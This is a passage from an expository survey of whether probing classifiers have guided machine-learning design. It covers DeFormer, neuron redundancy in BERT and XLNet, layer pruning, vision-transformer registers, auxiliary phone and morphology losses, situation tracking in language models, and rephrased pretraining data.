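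Much of the final accuracy came from the auxiliary losses. Without them, the split large model scored 87.5, which is 4.8 points below the original; with them, it was only 1.5 points below. On the small model, they reduced the drop from 2.7 points to 1.4. These losses train one model to imitate another, a method that was already common and did not come from probing. Cao and colleagues compare DeFormer with smaller models trained by imitation, such as DistilBERT, which had lost more than three points of F1 on SQuAD for a 1.6-fold speedup, but they say the comparison is not fully fair. DeFormer therefore did well against the alternatives of its time, but it was not shown to be clearly better than a method found without probing.

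### What happened to the problem DeFormer solved

Most large language models today are decoder-only models trained to predict the next token, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If the prompt puts the passage before the question, the passage vectors cannot depend on the question in any layer. A server can therefore store its computations for the passage and reuse them for every later question, which is called prompt caching.

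With the lengths used above, a twelve-layer decoder-only model compares 51,360 pairs per layer, or 616,320 in all. Once the server has stored the passage vectors, the model only needs to process the 20 question tokens. Each attends to the 300 passage tokens and the question so far, which makes 6,210 pairs per layer and 74,520 in all. That is more than an eightfold reduction, compared with fourfold for DeFormer. The saving applies to all twelve layers and does not affect accuracy, because the stored vectors are the same ones the model would have computed anyway. It did not require any finding about lower layers. The passage must come before the question, because a question placed first would change every passage vector.

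DeFormer's trade-off also arises when a system retrieves a different combination of passages for each question. The second passage in a prompt attends to the first, so the vectors the server stored for it are wrong when a different passage comes before it. To reuse stored vectors, the server has to process each passage separately, so the passages can't attend to one another, much as DeFormer's question and passage can't in the lower layers. As with DeFormer, engineers can test how much accuracy this loses.

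DeFormer passes only half of the fourth test. Its gain held for a larger BERT, but it is of little use to a decoder-only model that reads the passage first, because such a model already has the property that Cao and colleagues built in.

### Redundant neurons in BERT and XLNet

The other language-model example on Belinkov's list concerns the reuse of a finished model. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) studied how much of BERT and XLNet a particular task needs. They call each entry of a representation a neuron. BERT-base has 768 neurons in each of 13 layers, counting the input embeddings as a layer, or 9,984 in total. Engineers usually reuse such a model by feeding its representations to a small classifier and training only the classifier, which is the same arrangement as a probe.

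Dalvi and colleagues first looked for neurons that duplicate each other whatever the task. They recorded every neuron's activation on about 44,000 tokens of text and computed the correlation between each pair. The distance between neurons x and y was

distance(x, y) = 1 − |corr(x, y)|

so that two neurons that rise and fall together, or in exact opposition, are close. They grouped nearby neurons into clusters, picked one neuron at random from each and trained classifiers on those alone. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's this way without losing average accuracy. About 95% of the clusters, under a stricter grouping, contained only neurons from the same layer or from neighbouring ones.

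They then used linear probes to find layers that a given task can do without. They trained a probe on each layer and counted the layer as redundant for the task if its probe performed within 1% of a classifier trained on all the layers together. For word-level tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, up to 11 layers of BERT and up to 10 of XLNet were redundant. For recognising whether one sentence follows from another, on a small dataset called RTE, no layer of BERT was redundant. They also count a neuron as redundant if it is irrelevant to the task, even if no other neuron resembles it.

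Their procedure for reusing a model combines these measurements:

1. Train a probe for each layer and find the lowest one whose probe comes close to the oracle. Run the model only up to that layer and keep the vectors from all layers so far.
2. Cluster the neurons in those vectors and keep one from each cluster.
3. Train a linear classifier on what remains, rank the neurons by its weights and keep the smallest set that still performs well.

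For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the first step cut the features from 9,984 to 2,304 and the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. The other two steps left 300 neurons, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. The averages over all tasks were as follows.

| Model and kind of task | Accuracy, all neurons (%) | Accuracy after selection (%) | Layers used, of 13 | Neurons kept | Speedup of the model |
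|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 93.0 | 92.0 | 5.3 | 425 | 2.8× |
| XLNet, word-level | 93.4 | 92.2 | 2.5 | 400 | 6.2× |
| BERT, sentence-level | 85.5 | 84.0 | 11.6 | 90 | 1.1× |
| XLNet, sentence-level | 84.8 | 84.0 | 8.1 | 150 | 1.6× |

Dalvi and colleagues report keeping 97% of the performance with at most 10% of the neurons. The 10% counts only the neurons passed to the final classifier. The model still has to compute every neuron in the layers it runs, so BERT does not shrink to a tenth of its size. In one test, discarding neurons made the classifier train about five times faster. The model itself runs faster by skipping layers, but BERT skips almost none on sentence-level tasks.

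For sentence-level tasks, the researchers used the vector of a special token at the start of the text, taken from a model already fine-tuned on the task. Such a model has learned to put the answer in that vector, so it's not surprising that these tasks needed very few neurons, such as ten to tell whether two questions were duplicates.

This is a better case for probing than DeFormer in one respect, because a probe picks the layer at which to stop. Selectivity also matters less here, since the engineer will use a classifier of the same kind. The choice of neurons is more doubtful, because a method that takes less computation may do nearly as well. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Vedant Nanda (not Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind), Speicher and colleagues picked neurons at random from the second-to-last layer of image models. On CIFAR10, a set of pictures in ten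 classes, a linear probe trained on a random 20% of that layer's neurons in ResNet50 came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer.

While keeping at least 90% of full performance, Nanda and colleagues could randomly drop 90% of ResNet50's neurons for CIFAR10 but only 20% for a set of flower pictures with 102 classes. They also warn that using fewer neurons can widen the differences in accuracy between classes. Their result doesn't refute the earlier procedure, because they studied image models and used one layer, whereas Dalvi and colleagues combined many. It does show that a high score on few neurons is weak evidence that the ranking found especially useful ones.

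Dalvi and colleagues also found that word-level tasks needed few layers and many neurons, while sentence-level tasks needed many layers and few neurons. They therefore suggested changing the architecture to a pyramid shape, with wide lower layers and narrow upper ones. They left this for future work, and lacked the computing power to run even the large versions of BERT and XLNet.

### Layer pruning

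Engineers can also permanently delete layers from a trained model, which is called layer pruning. Dalvi and colleagues noted that several groups had already removed layers or attention heads with little loss, but that none had decided what to remove by measuring where the redundancy was. They hoped their own measurements would guide such work.

One prominent later method measures redundancy without a probe. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) tested layer pruning on large language models, choosing which layers to remove by comparing representations directly. To remove n layers, the method finds the layer ℓ for which the angle between the representations at ℓ and ℓ + n is smallest, and deletes the n layers that begin there. The rationale is that the model can do without layers that barely change the representations passing through them. A small amount of fine-tuning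 then repairs the break between the remaining layers.

The measurements showed that deeper layers, apart from the very last, resemble their neighbours more than shallow layers do. That suggested the even simpler rule of deleting layers from the second-to-last downwards until enough are gone. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports that a substantial fraction of the deepest layers can be removed with minimal harm to question-answering scores. Dalvi and colleagues also advised pruning the upper layers hardest, but not because of similarity between neighbours, which they had found to be greatest in the lower layers of BERT and XLNet.

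Comparing representations, unlike probing, requires no labels and no property chosen in advance. But a layer that changes the representation little may still do something that a given benchmark doesn't test. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that layer pruning harms test-time scaling, the improvement models gain from spending more computation on an answer, for instance by reasoning longer. An engineer who tested a pruned model only on short question-answering tasks could have missed this harm.

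### Registers in vision transformers

Probes played a clearer part in a change to image models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and turns each one into a token. It adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed that LOST, which locates objects from a model's internal features, worked well with a 2021 model called DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background, where the tokens had vectors about ten times as long as the others.

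These outliers made up roughly 2% of the tokens. They appeared around the middle of the network, only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as patches of plain sky. To learn what information the outliers held, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on them and on ordinary patch tokens.

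| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the picture (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet class of the picture (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 |

The outlier tokens held less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. On the aircraft task, a single outlier token scored close to the class token's 87.3%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize patches with little useful information and reuse their tokens as working memory, storing information about the whole image. They did not consider this bad in itself, but it destroyed local detail needed for tasks such as outlining objects.

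Their remedy was to add a few extra tokens that the model could use as memory. They called these tokens registers, after the small storage slots in a processor, gave them learned starting values, and discarded them at the output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (which learns from captions) and DeiT-III (which learns from labels) with and without registers. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches in all three models. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

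| Model | Object discovery, without → with registers | Segmentation, without → with registers | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 |

The object discovery figures are LOST's scores on a standard set of photographs (VOC 2007), and the other columns come from linear classifiers on the frozen models. The large gain is in object discovery, the task that had revealed the fault, but DINOv2 with registers still scores below the original DINO's 61.9. OpenCLIP did not improve, apparently because LOST used features that already had no outliers. Probing also confirmed that the new tokens had taken over the outliers' role. On the aircraft task, a model's single register scored 71.1%, compared with 73.3% for the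 outliers in the model without a register.

Probes helped to determine the remedy, although the fault itself was discovered through a failed application, the attention maps and the length of the vectors. The probes showed that the outliers held information about the whole picture, so it made sense to give that information somewhere else to go. If the outliers had held nothing useful, a designer could have tried to suppress them. A later intervention supports this reading. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) zeroed the neurons that produce the outliers in one OpenCLIP model, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%.

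Tokens similar to registers already existed. Darcet and colleagues credit the Memory Transformer of 2020, which added memory tokens to a translation model and improved its output. Another group had tried such tokens for fine-tuning vision models and found that they did not transfer well between tasks. Trial and error could therefore have led to registers, but the probing results provided an explanation of what such tokens were for and a reason to include them from the start of pretraining.

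Jiang and colleagues also found an alternative that needs no new training. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer, which activate wherever an outlier is about to form. They then added one blank token to an already trained model and redirected the activity of these "register neurons" to it. With DINOv2, the object discovery score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a version trained with registers, and the segmentation score matched that version's at 49.1. They found the neurons by averaging activations and used linear probes only to check the result. Anyone who already has a large model would probably prefer this to retraining.

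Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of the original work. On the largest DINOv2 model, their probes matched the original results. Position accuracy was 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for outliers, while image classification accuracy was 50.0% for ordinary tokens and 68.3% for outliers. Across four sizes of DINOv2, the published versions with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points better on ImageNet. Other claims did not generalise. Some small models also had outliers, and some bright spots in attention maps had no unusually long vector behind them. Two transformers that process images at several scales also divided information between their tokens differently. In one, the outliers predicted position perfectly but did worse than ordinary tokens at classification. Why outliers form remains unknown.

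Registers still worked in a much larger model. *DINOv3* (2025) uses four registers in a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times the size of the largest DINOv2, and reports that the lengths of the patch vectors stayed stable throughout training. However, the patch vectors gradually came to resemble the class token, and segmentation got worse after about 200,000 training steps even as classification improved. Registers did not prevent this, so the DINOv3 team added a training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the model.

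The trained models rely on their registers. Setting the registers to zero in an 86-million-parameter DINOv3 model lowered classification accuracy by 36.5 points, according to *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026). As the title indicates, this drop overstates how much the model depends on what the registers contain.

Registers have been adopted less consistently outside the DINO family. SigLIP2, a widely used model that links pictures with text, comes without trained registers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that SigLIP2's outliers are much more severe than DINOv2's, and reduces them by adding registers to the already trained model, as Jiang and colleagues did. Even DINOv3 is sometimes trained without registers, as in the 24-layer version in *Growing to See* (2026), a study of more efficient pretraining.

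## Training changes that followed probing results

The diode in Alain and Bengio's diagrams meant that training a probe never changes the network. If the diode is removed, the probe's errors change the layers beneath it, and the probe becomes an auxiliary loss. This gives researchers an obvious way to act on a probing result, but the result doesn't settle where to attach the loss. Researchers have tried supervising the layer where the property is already easiest to recover, because they expected the network to do that work best there. They have also tried supervising a part of the network where the property is missing, because they expected the gap to do harm.

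### Speech recognition

Older speech recognisers first identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. They then use a pronunciation dictionary to turn phones into words and a language model to pick likely sequences of words. An end-to-end recogniser replaces all these parts with one network that maps audio to text. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) tested whether such a network learns phones without being taught them. They froze DeepSpeech2, a recogniser trained on 1,000 hours of read English, and trained a probe at each layer to label every short slice of audio with one of 60 phones.

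DeepSpeech2 has two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring slices of audio, followed by seven recurrent layers, which carry information along the recording. The probe was more accurate on the first convolutional layer than on the raw input, and much less accurate on the second. Its accuracy then rose through the recurrent layers to 33.67% at the fifth and fell after that. Always guessing the most common phone would score 7.25%. In a lighter version with five recurrent layers, the best recurrent layer was the third, at 37.77%. But the lighter version got 15% of words wrong, against 12% for the heavier one, so more phone information in the recurrent layers did not mean better transcripts.

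Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, found much the same rise and fall across layers in English and Arabic, on three datasets. Some of this pattern may come from the set-up. Each convolutional layer in DeepSpeech2 halves the number of slices, so the probe's training examples fell from 988,012 at the input to 233,916 after the second convolution. When Belinkov and Glass ran the convolutions at full resolution, the curve over the recurrent layers became smoother, but the large drop at the second convolution remained.

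Belinkov and Glass hoped their results would guide the joint training of phone recognition and transcription, which they acknowledged other researchers had already proposed. Toshniwal, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning with Low-Level Auxiliary Tasks for Encoder-Decoder Based Speech Recognition*, had built a recogniser that wrote out characters and, during training, also predicted phones from an intermediate layer. On development data (recordings set aside for comparing versions of a model), the word error rate was 26.0% without the phone loss, 24.9% with it at the third of four layers, and 25.9% with it at the fourth. Training the second layer to predict subdivisions of phones, the units older recognisers use, lowered the rate to 24.1%. On the test calls, the best combination lowered it from 33.7% to 32.0%, while a phone loss at the top layer brought no gain.

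Toshniwal and colleagues expected lower layers to suit lower-level tasks partly because earlier studies of speech and image networks had found layers specialising in this way. At least one of the speech studies they cite used clustering and classifiers to look for phonetic information, which is close to probing. Probing-like work therefore influenced the idea, but indirectly and alongside other sources. Søgaard and Goldberg had already supervised the lower layers of a language-processing network with simpler tasks in 2016. A 2007 attempt to add a phone loss to the first layer of a two-layer digit recogniser did not improve the recogniser.

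#### The phone loss at layer i

Krishna, Toshniwal and Livescu (2018), in *Hierarchical Multitask Learning for CTC-Based Speech Recognition*, studied the placement of the loss more thoroughly. Their recogniser had five recurrent layers, and they trained it on roughly 300 hours of telephone conversations, the same corpus that Toshniwal and colleagues had used. It wrote its transcripts in subwords, pieces of words from a vocabulary of 1,000. The training loss was

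L = λ L_subword(h^N) + (1 − λ) L_phone(h^i)

where h^N is the output of the last layer (here N = 5), h^i is the output of layer i, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two tasks. With λ = 1 the phone loss disappears, which gives the baseline.

Both losses use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step the network outputs either a label or a blank. A fixed rule merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks, so "f, f, blank, er, blank" becomes "f er". The loss is low when all the sequences that reduce to the right answer have a high total probability, so nobody has to mark when each sound occurs in the recording. The correct phones come from looking up each word of the transcript in a pronunciation dictionary. The engineers discard the phone output after training, so the finished recogniser is no larger or slower than the baseline.

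Krishna and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and tried the phone loss at every layer. The table gives error rates on development data. The phone error rate measures the auxiliary output's errors in predicting phones.

| Position of the phone loss | Word error, all data (%) | Phone error, all data (%) | Word error, 25% of data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25.5 | – | 39.7 |
| Layer 1 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 36.1 |
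| Layer 2 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Layer 3 | 21.5 | 17.0 | 33.4 |
| Layer 4 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| Layer 5 | 22.8 | 13.2 | 33.2 |

The phone loss reduced word error by four points when attached to layer 3, but had no effect at layer 1. Attaching it to the last layer, the usual way to train a network on two tasks, already reduced the error by 2.7 points, so a finding about layers could have contributed only the remaining 1.3.

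The version with the loss at layer 3 reduced word error on the test calls from 27.7% to 24.7%. Krishna and colleagues also tried training the lower layers on phones first and then the whole network on subwords alone. That did equally well on the test calls, and combining the two methods reduced word error to 24.3%.

#### Would the probe have found the right layer?

Krishna and colleagues' results seemed to clash with those of Belinkov and Glass, who had found the first layer most useful for classifying phones. An engineer who followed that finding would have put the auxiliary loss at layer 1, the only position that brought no gain with the full data. Krishna and colleagues considered the two findings compatible, because Belinkov and Glass probed a network trained only to produce characters and kept its weights fixed, whereas an auxiliary loss changes the weights. But they concluded that it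 would be hard to find the best layer for an auxiliary loss with an offline test on the baseline model.

The mismatch is partly due to how the layers are counted. The "first layer" of DeepSpeech2 is a convolution, and the network that Krishna and colleagues trained has no convolutions. Among recurrent layers, the probe's peak in the lighter DeepSpeech2 came at the third of five, which is also where the phone loss worked best. That could easily be chance, since there were only five layers, and in the larger DeepSpeech2 the peak came at the fifth of seven. The match therefore doesn't show that the probe is a reliable guide, but the mismatch is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

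The best layer for the loss also changed with the amount of training data. With a quarter of the data, placing it at the last layer worked slightly better than at layer 3. With a tenth, the baseline failed to train at all, while the versions with the loss at layer 2, 4 or 5 tied at 44.7%. Probing one trained network can't show this, and with a tenth of the data there was no working baseline to probe.

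Phone error kept falling as the loss moved up the network to layer 5, but word recognition was best at layer 3. Someone who chose the layer by phone error would have picked layer 5, which was worse for transcription.

A system trained without phones did at least as well. Sanabria and Metze (2018), in *Hierarchical Multitask Learning with CTC*, attached losses to successive layers that predicted characters, then subwords from vocabularies of about 300, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 14.0% on one half of the test calls, compared with 17.9% for the best model of Krishna and colleagues. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the losses themselves, but each team's gain over its own baseline was similar, at about three and a half points. Sanabria and Metze's method needed no pronunciation dictionary. They based their design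 on the general observation that the layers of deep networks learn a hierarchy of representations.

Probing partly motivated this experiment, as Belinkov says. Krishna and colleagues cite his and Glass's result as evidence that speech recognisers learn phones as an intermediate step in producing text, and that result made the experiment look promising. But the technique already existed, and Krishna's team chose the layer by training a network for each candidate.

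### Translation

In speech, researchers added supervision for something the network already learned by itself. A study of machine translation used the opposite reasoning. Translation networks of that period had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one word at a time. An attention mechanism let the decoder draw on the encoder's vectors for the most relevant source words. Earlier probing by Belinkov and others had found that the encoder's vectors contained a lot of information about morphology, the endings and other changes of form that mark features such as case, gender and tense, and that the decoder's vectors contained much less.

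Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*, tried to explain this gap and then close it. They trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks, between English and two languages with complicated morphology, German and Czech. They then froze each system and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict a word's full morphological tag, from 214 possible tags in German and 368 in Czech.

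| Representation probed | German (%) | Czech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, reading the language | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Decoder, writing the language | 44.55 | 36.35 |
| Decoder trained without attention | 50.26 | 42.09 |
| Encoder vector of the most attended source word | 43.43 | 36.36 |
| Decoder vector joined with that encoder vector | 60.34 | 48.64 |

The decoder learned more morphology without attention. Joining the decoder's vector to the encoder's vector for the English word it was attending to also raised the probe's accuracy a good deal, so some of the morphology the probe missed in the decoder was elsewhere in the system. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the encoder and the attention mechanism help the decoder choose the right form, which leaves it less to learn.

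The comparison between encoder and decoder is also not quite fair, because a decoder's vector for a word is used to predict the next word and so may hold information about both. Dalvi and colleagues checked this by having the probe predict the next word's tag instead, and accuracy fell by almost 15%. They did not determine how the vector's information is divided between the two words, leaving that to future work.

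They then tried three ways to put morphology into the decoder:

- Joint generation makes the network write the translation and then the sequence of its morphological tags.
- Joint-data learning shows the network every source sentence twice, with a marker at the start that tells it whether to output words or tags.
- Multi-task learning gives the decoder two output layers, one for the word and one for its tag, on top of shared lower layers.

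The objective for multi-task learning, which training maximises, sums over the training sentences

(1 − λ) log P(t | s) + λ log P(m | s)

where s is the source sentence, t its translation and m the tags of the translation. This has the same shape as the loss for the speech recogniser, except that λ now weights the auxiliary task.

Joint generation made translation worse. The tags come long after the words they describe, so the network has to attend to each source word twice, and the two tasks may share too little. The other methods improved translation by 0.2 to 0.6 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between a translation and a human one. Multi-task learning did best. English to German improved most. English to Czech improved less, possibly because it had 40% less training data. The gain was also smaller from German into English, which has little morphology to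 learn.

The remedies raised the decoder's tagging accuracy by about 3%, a small gain given that it had trailed the encoder by about 45 points in German. Dalvi and colleagues had some reason to doubt that the gap mattered much. In their slides, they pointed out that decoders already translate well into languages with rich morphology, and asked whether the decoder needs to learn more of it. Their experiments on attention suggest that it doesn't, because it can look up the information it needs instead of storing it. As with phones and words, the network that was best at tagging was not the best at translation. Translation quality peaked at λ = 0.2, and giving the tags more weight improved tagging but worsened translation.

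Of the training changes here, this one follows most closely from its probing result, because the remedy addressed both the property and the part of the network that the probe identified. Other groups had reached similar remedies without that result. In 2016 García-Martínez and colleagues built a translation system that predicted each word's base form and its morphology separately, and others had trained translation systems to output syntax along with words. Dalvi and colleagues compared their methods with a plain baseline and with one another, but not with these systems.

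Probing also restricted the systems Dalvi and colleagues could test. Translation systems had begun to split rare words into subwords, which helps with unfamiliar word forms, but the researchers kept whole words because their tagging tools and analysis worked on whole words. A system with subwords might have had less trouble with German endings, and so gained less from the tags.

### Keeping track of a situation

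Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas probed whether a model keeps track of what is happening in a story, which is closer to understanding than traditional linguistic categories such as phones and case endings. Suppose a text says that a chest contains only a key, and the reader's character then picks up the key. The chest is now empty, though the text doesn't say so, and a model that then describes taking something out of it has made a mistake.

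In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested two pretrained language models, BART and T5, after fine-tuning them on two sets of texts in which the true situation is always known. In Alchemy, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms and opens containers. The probe received the model's vectors for the words that mention an entity, together with the model's vector for a statement such as "the chest is empty", and classified the statement as true, false or still unknown.

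In TextWorld, the probe on T5 got every statement about the situation right 53.8% of the time. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start got them all right 9.7% of the time, and the best probe of an untrained network did so 11.3% of the time. In Alchemy, the probe got the whole situation right only 14.3% of the time, but it was right about individual beakers 75.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed.

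Unlike the speech and translation studies, Li and colleagues also ran an intervention. They took two Alchemy texts with the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. They then replaced the model's vectors for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the mixed vectors did. Of the instructions T5 wrote next, 75.4% made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts. The model therefore used the information that the probe had found, at least in this simple world. Li and colleagues left open whether a model's mistakes come from errors in these representations, which someone trying to improve the model would need to know.

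#### Training on explicit states

A year later the same three researchers tried to make models more coherent by training them on descriptions of the situation. The method of Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, adds an auxiliary decoder that reads the encoder's output and has to write out the state of the world in ordinary sentences. Training maximises

Σ log p(T′ | T) + Σ log p(S | T)

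where T is the text so far, T′ is the text that comes next and S is the description of the state. The first sum runs over all the training texts, the second only over those for which someone has supplied a description. Since both decoders read the same encoder output, whatever the encoder learns to record about the state is also available when the model writes the next sentence.

Descriptions of states take a lot of work to write, so Li and colleagues also have the model infer the missing ones. For a text without a description, the model generates several candidates. The procedure keeps the one that is likely given the preceding text and helps predict the text that follows. It then trains the model on the chosen descriptions and repeats the process with the improved model.

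They fine-tuned BART on 1,000 examples, with descriptions for none, half or all of them. They also tested GPT-3, a much larger model, without changing its weights. They put a few examples with descriptions into the prompt, and GPT-3 wrote out the state before judging or continuing the text. The TextWorld score is the percentage of the model's next actions that are possible in the game. The score for TRIP, a set of five-sentence stories, is the percentage of stories in which the model correctly judges the plausibility of every sentence.

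| Model and task | Text only | Some states given | Some given, the rest inferred | All states given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, TextWorld | 79.4 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 81.5 |
| BART, TRIP | 36.5 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3, TextWorld | 67.4 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3, TRIP | 59.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 70.7 |

Coherence improved by 4 to 11 points across all four settings, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Li and colleagues trained BART eight times in each condition, and the standard errors on TextWorld were 2.4 points for text only and 1.4 for the best version. If the runs were independent, the four-point gain there is only about one and a half times its standard error. The gain on TRIP is about twice its standard error. They could afford to run each GPT-3 experiment only once.

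More surprisingly, supervising BART with the full state of the TextWorld game, including rooms the player had not yet seen, did not help. It scored 78.0, slightly less than with text only. The useful description contained only facts that the text had already established and that could affect the next action. If the player is in the attic with an old key, for example, the description should mention the key and leave out the chest in the kitchen. The 2021 probe had looked for everything the text established about the entities it mentioned, so the information that revealed the model's ability was not the best information to train on. In TextWorld, the models did better with half of the trimmed descriptions plus inferred ones than with the complete set.

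The choice of labels also mattered on stories. In a smaller test with GPT-3, TRIP's own annotations of each entity's state raised accuracy from 59.3% to 62.8%. Annotations that Li and colleagues wrote based on the TextWorld results raised it to 68.1%.

#### What the probe contributed

The same three people wrote both papers, so the 2021 result very likely influenced the 2022 method, but the published connection is slight. Li and colleagues cite their earlier study for the procedure that turns facts into sentences. They justify the method with theories of how people understand stories and evidence that models represent entities badly.

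The idea of giving a model explicit states also predates the probe. *Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models* (2017) described a recurrent language model that kept a vector for each entity and updated it as the text went on. This model predicted text better than a strong recurrent model without such vectors. The 2022 method has the advantage of working with an ordinary pretrained model, without a special architecture.

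Li and colleagues compared their method with training on more text. Training BART on 10,000 TextWorld examples without descriptions gave a score of 83.6, almost the same as training it on 1,000 examples and 500 descriptions. Whether the method is worthwhile therefore depends on whether one description is easier to obtain than eighteen more texts. For most kinds of writing, the texts are easier to obtain. For GPT-3, the limit is prompt length, and descriptions did better within it. A prompt with 80 annotated TRIP sentences scored 70.7%, while one of the same length with 229 plain sentences scored 60.5%.

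The GPT-3 version is closely related to asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. That practice came from separate work on arithmetic and question answering, and it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which facts the model should track.

### Rewriting the training text

A different kind of remedy changes the training data and leaves the network and its objective alone. The clearest example with probes comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They invented 100,000 people and generated a short biography for each, with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Because the people don't exist,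 a correct answer can only come from the biographies.

When each biography appeared in a single wording, the models learned to recite the biographies but could answer hardly any questions about the people in the test half. More fine-tuning did not fix this. When the training text included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of the questions.

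Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They trained nearly linear classifiers to predict each of a person's attributes from the model's vectors at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single wording of each biography, a probe could recover the employer only from the words just before the biography named it. The model had tied the fact to the preceding sentences. When the model had been trained on varied wordings, a probe could recover the employer from the vector for the person's name, which a question also contains. Probe accuracy rose and fell with the model's ability to answer questions.

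They recommended two changes to how large models are trained. The first was to use a small auxiliary model to rewrite pretraining text in several ways. The second was to include some question-and-answer material in pretraining, while the model is still learning how to store facts, instead of leaving it all until fine-tuning.

The probes explained why this remedy works, but engineers would have found it without them, because the test questions already showed that a single wording failed and several wordings worked. The probing results also gave a reason to expect the result to carry over to other kinds of facts, since any text that always presents its facts in the same order should cause the same problem.

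Probing played a larger role in a later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), in which Tian Ye and colleagues worked with school maths problems. Probes could often detect from a model's internal vectors that it had started a step it couldn't yet complete. Letting the model go back whenever a probe detected this improved its answers only a little. Pretraining it on solutions in which a wrong step is immediately followed by its correction helped more, and also worked better than pretraining on the same amount of error-free text. Probing had revealed an ability that the model wasn't using, and the new data taught the model to use it. But the study used only small models and artificial problems.

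Rewriting pretraining text has since become common practice, though probing results do not seem to be the main reason. In January 2024, four months after Part 3.1, Pratyush Maini and colleagues published *Rephrasing the Web*. They had a language model paraphrase web pages, for instance in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and trained new models on a mix of the originals and the paraphrases. Their stated concern, which is unrelated to where a model stores facts, was that web text is noisy and badly written, so learning from it takes a lot of data and computing.

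Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, rewrote knowledge-rich text to train its Kimi K2 model, and its technical report (2025) cites the method of Maini and colleagues as an inspiration. However, the company's reasons are closer to those of Allen-Zhu and Li. It says that one pass over a text is not enough for a model to absorb the knowledge in it, and that each repetition of the same text helps less. In its own comparison, a model trained on rewritten versions answered more factual questions correctly than one trained repeatedly on the originals. This result on real text supports the finding about biographies, whichever line of work deserves credit for the practice.

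## Probes used to choose between models and layers

A developer who needs a language model can usually choose among several trained ones, each with a dozen or more layers whose vectors could feed a small classifier. Probing might help with these choices even if it never changes how anyone designs a model. Probes take little compute to train, so a developer could probe every candidate and do the compute-heavy work only on the best one. But the developer could also try each candidate on the task itself, so a probe is worth using only if it takes less compute than that trial and usually leads to the same choice.

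Whether a probe helps a developer choose between models or layers depends largely on the property it predicts. A developer who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can train the probe to do that, which tests each model or layer directly on the task. If the probe predicts verb tense instead, the developer also needs evidence that models that do well on tense also do well on sorting reviews.

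### A translation system for each language

The translation example on Belinkov's list is based on probing by Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*. They trained recurrent translation systems for languages including German, Czech, Russian and Arabic, froze them, and trained linear probes for morphology, grammatical relations between words and categories of meaning.

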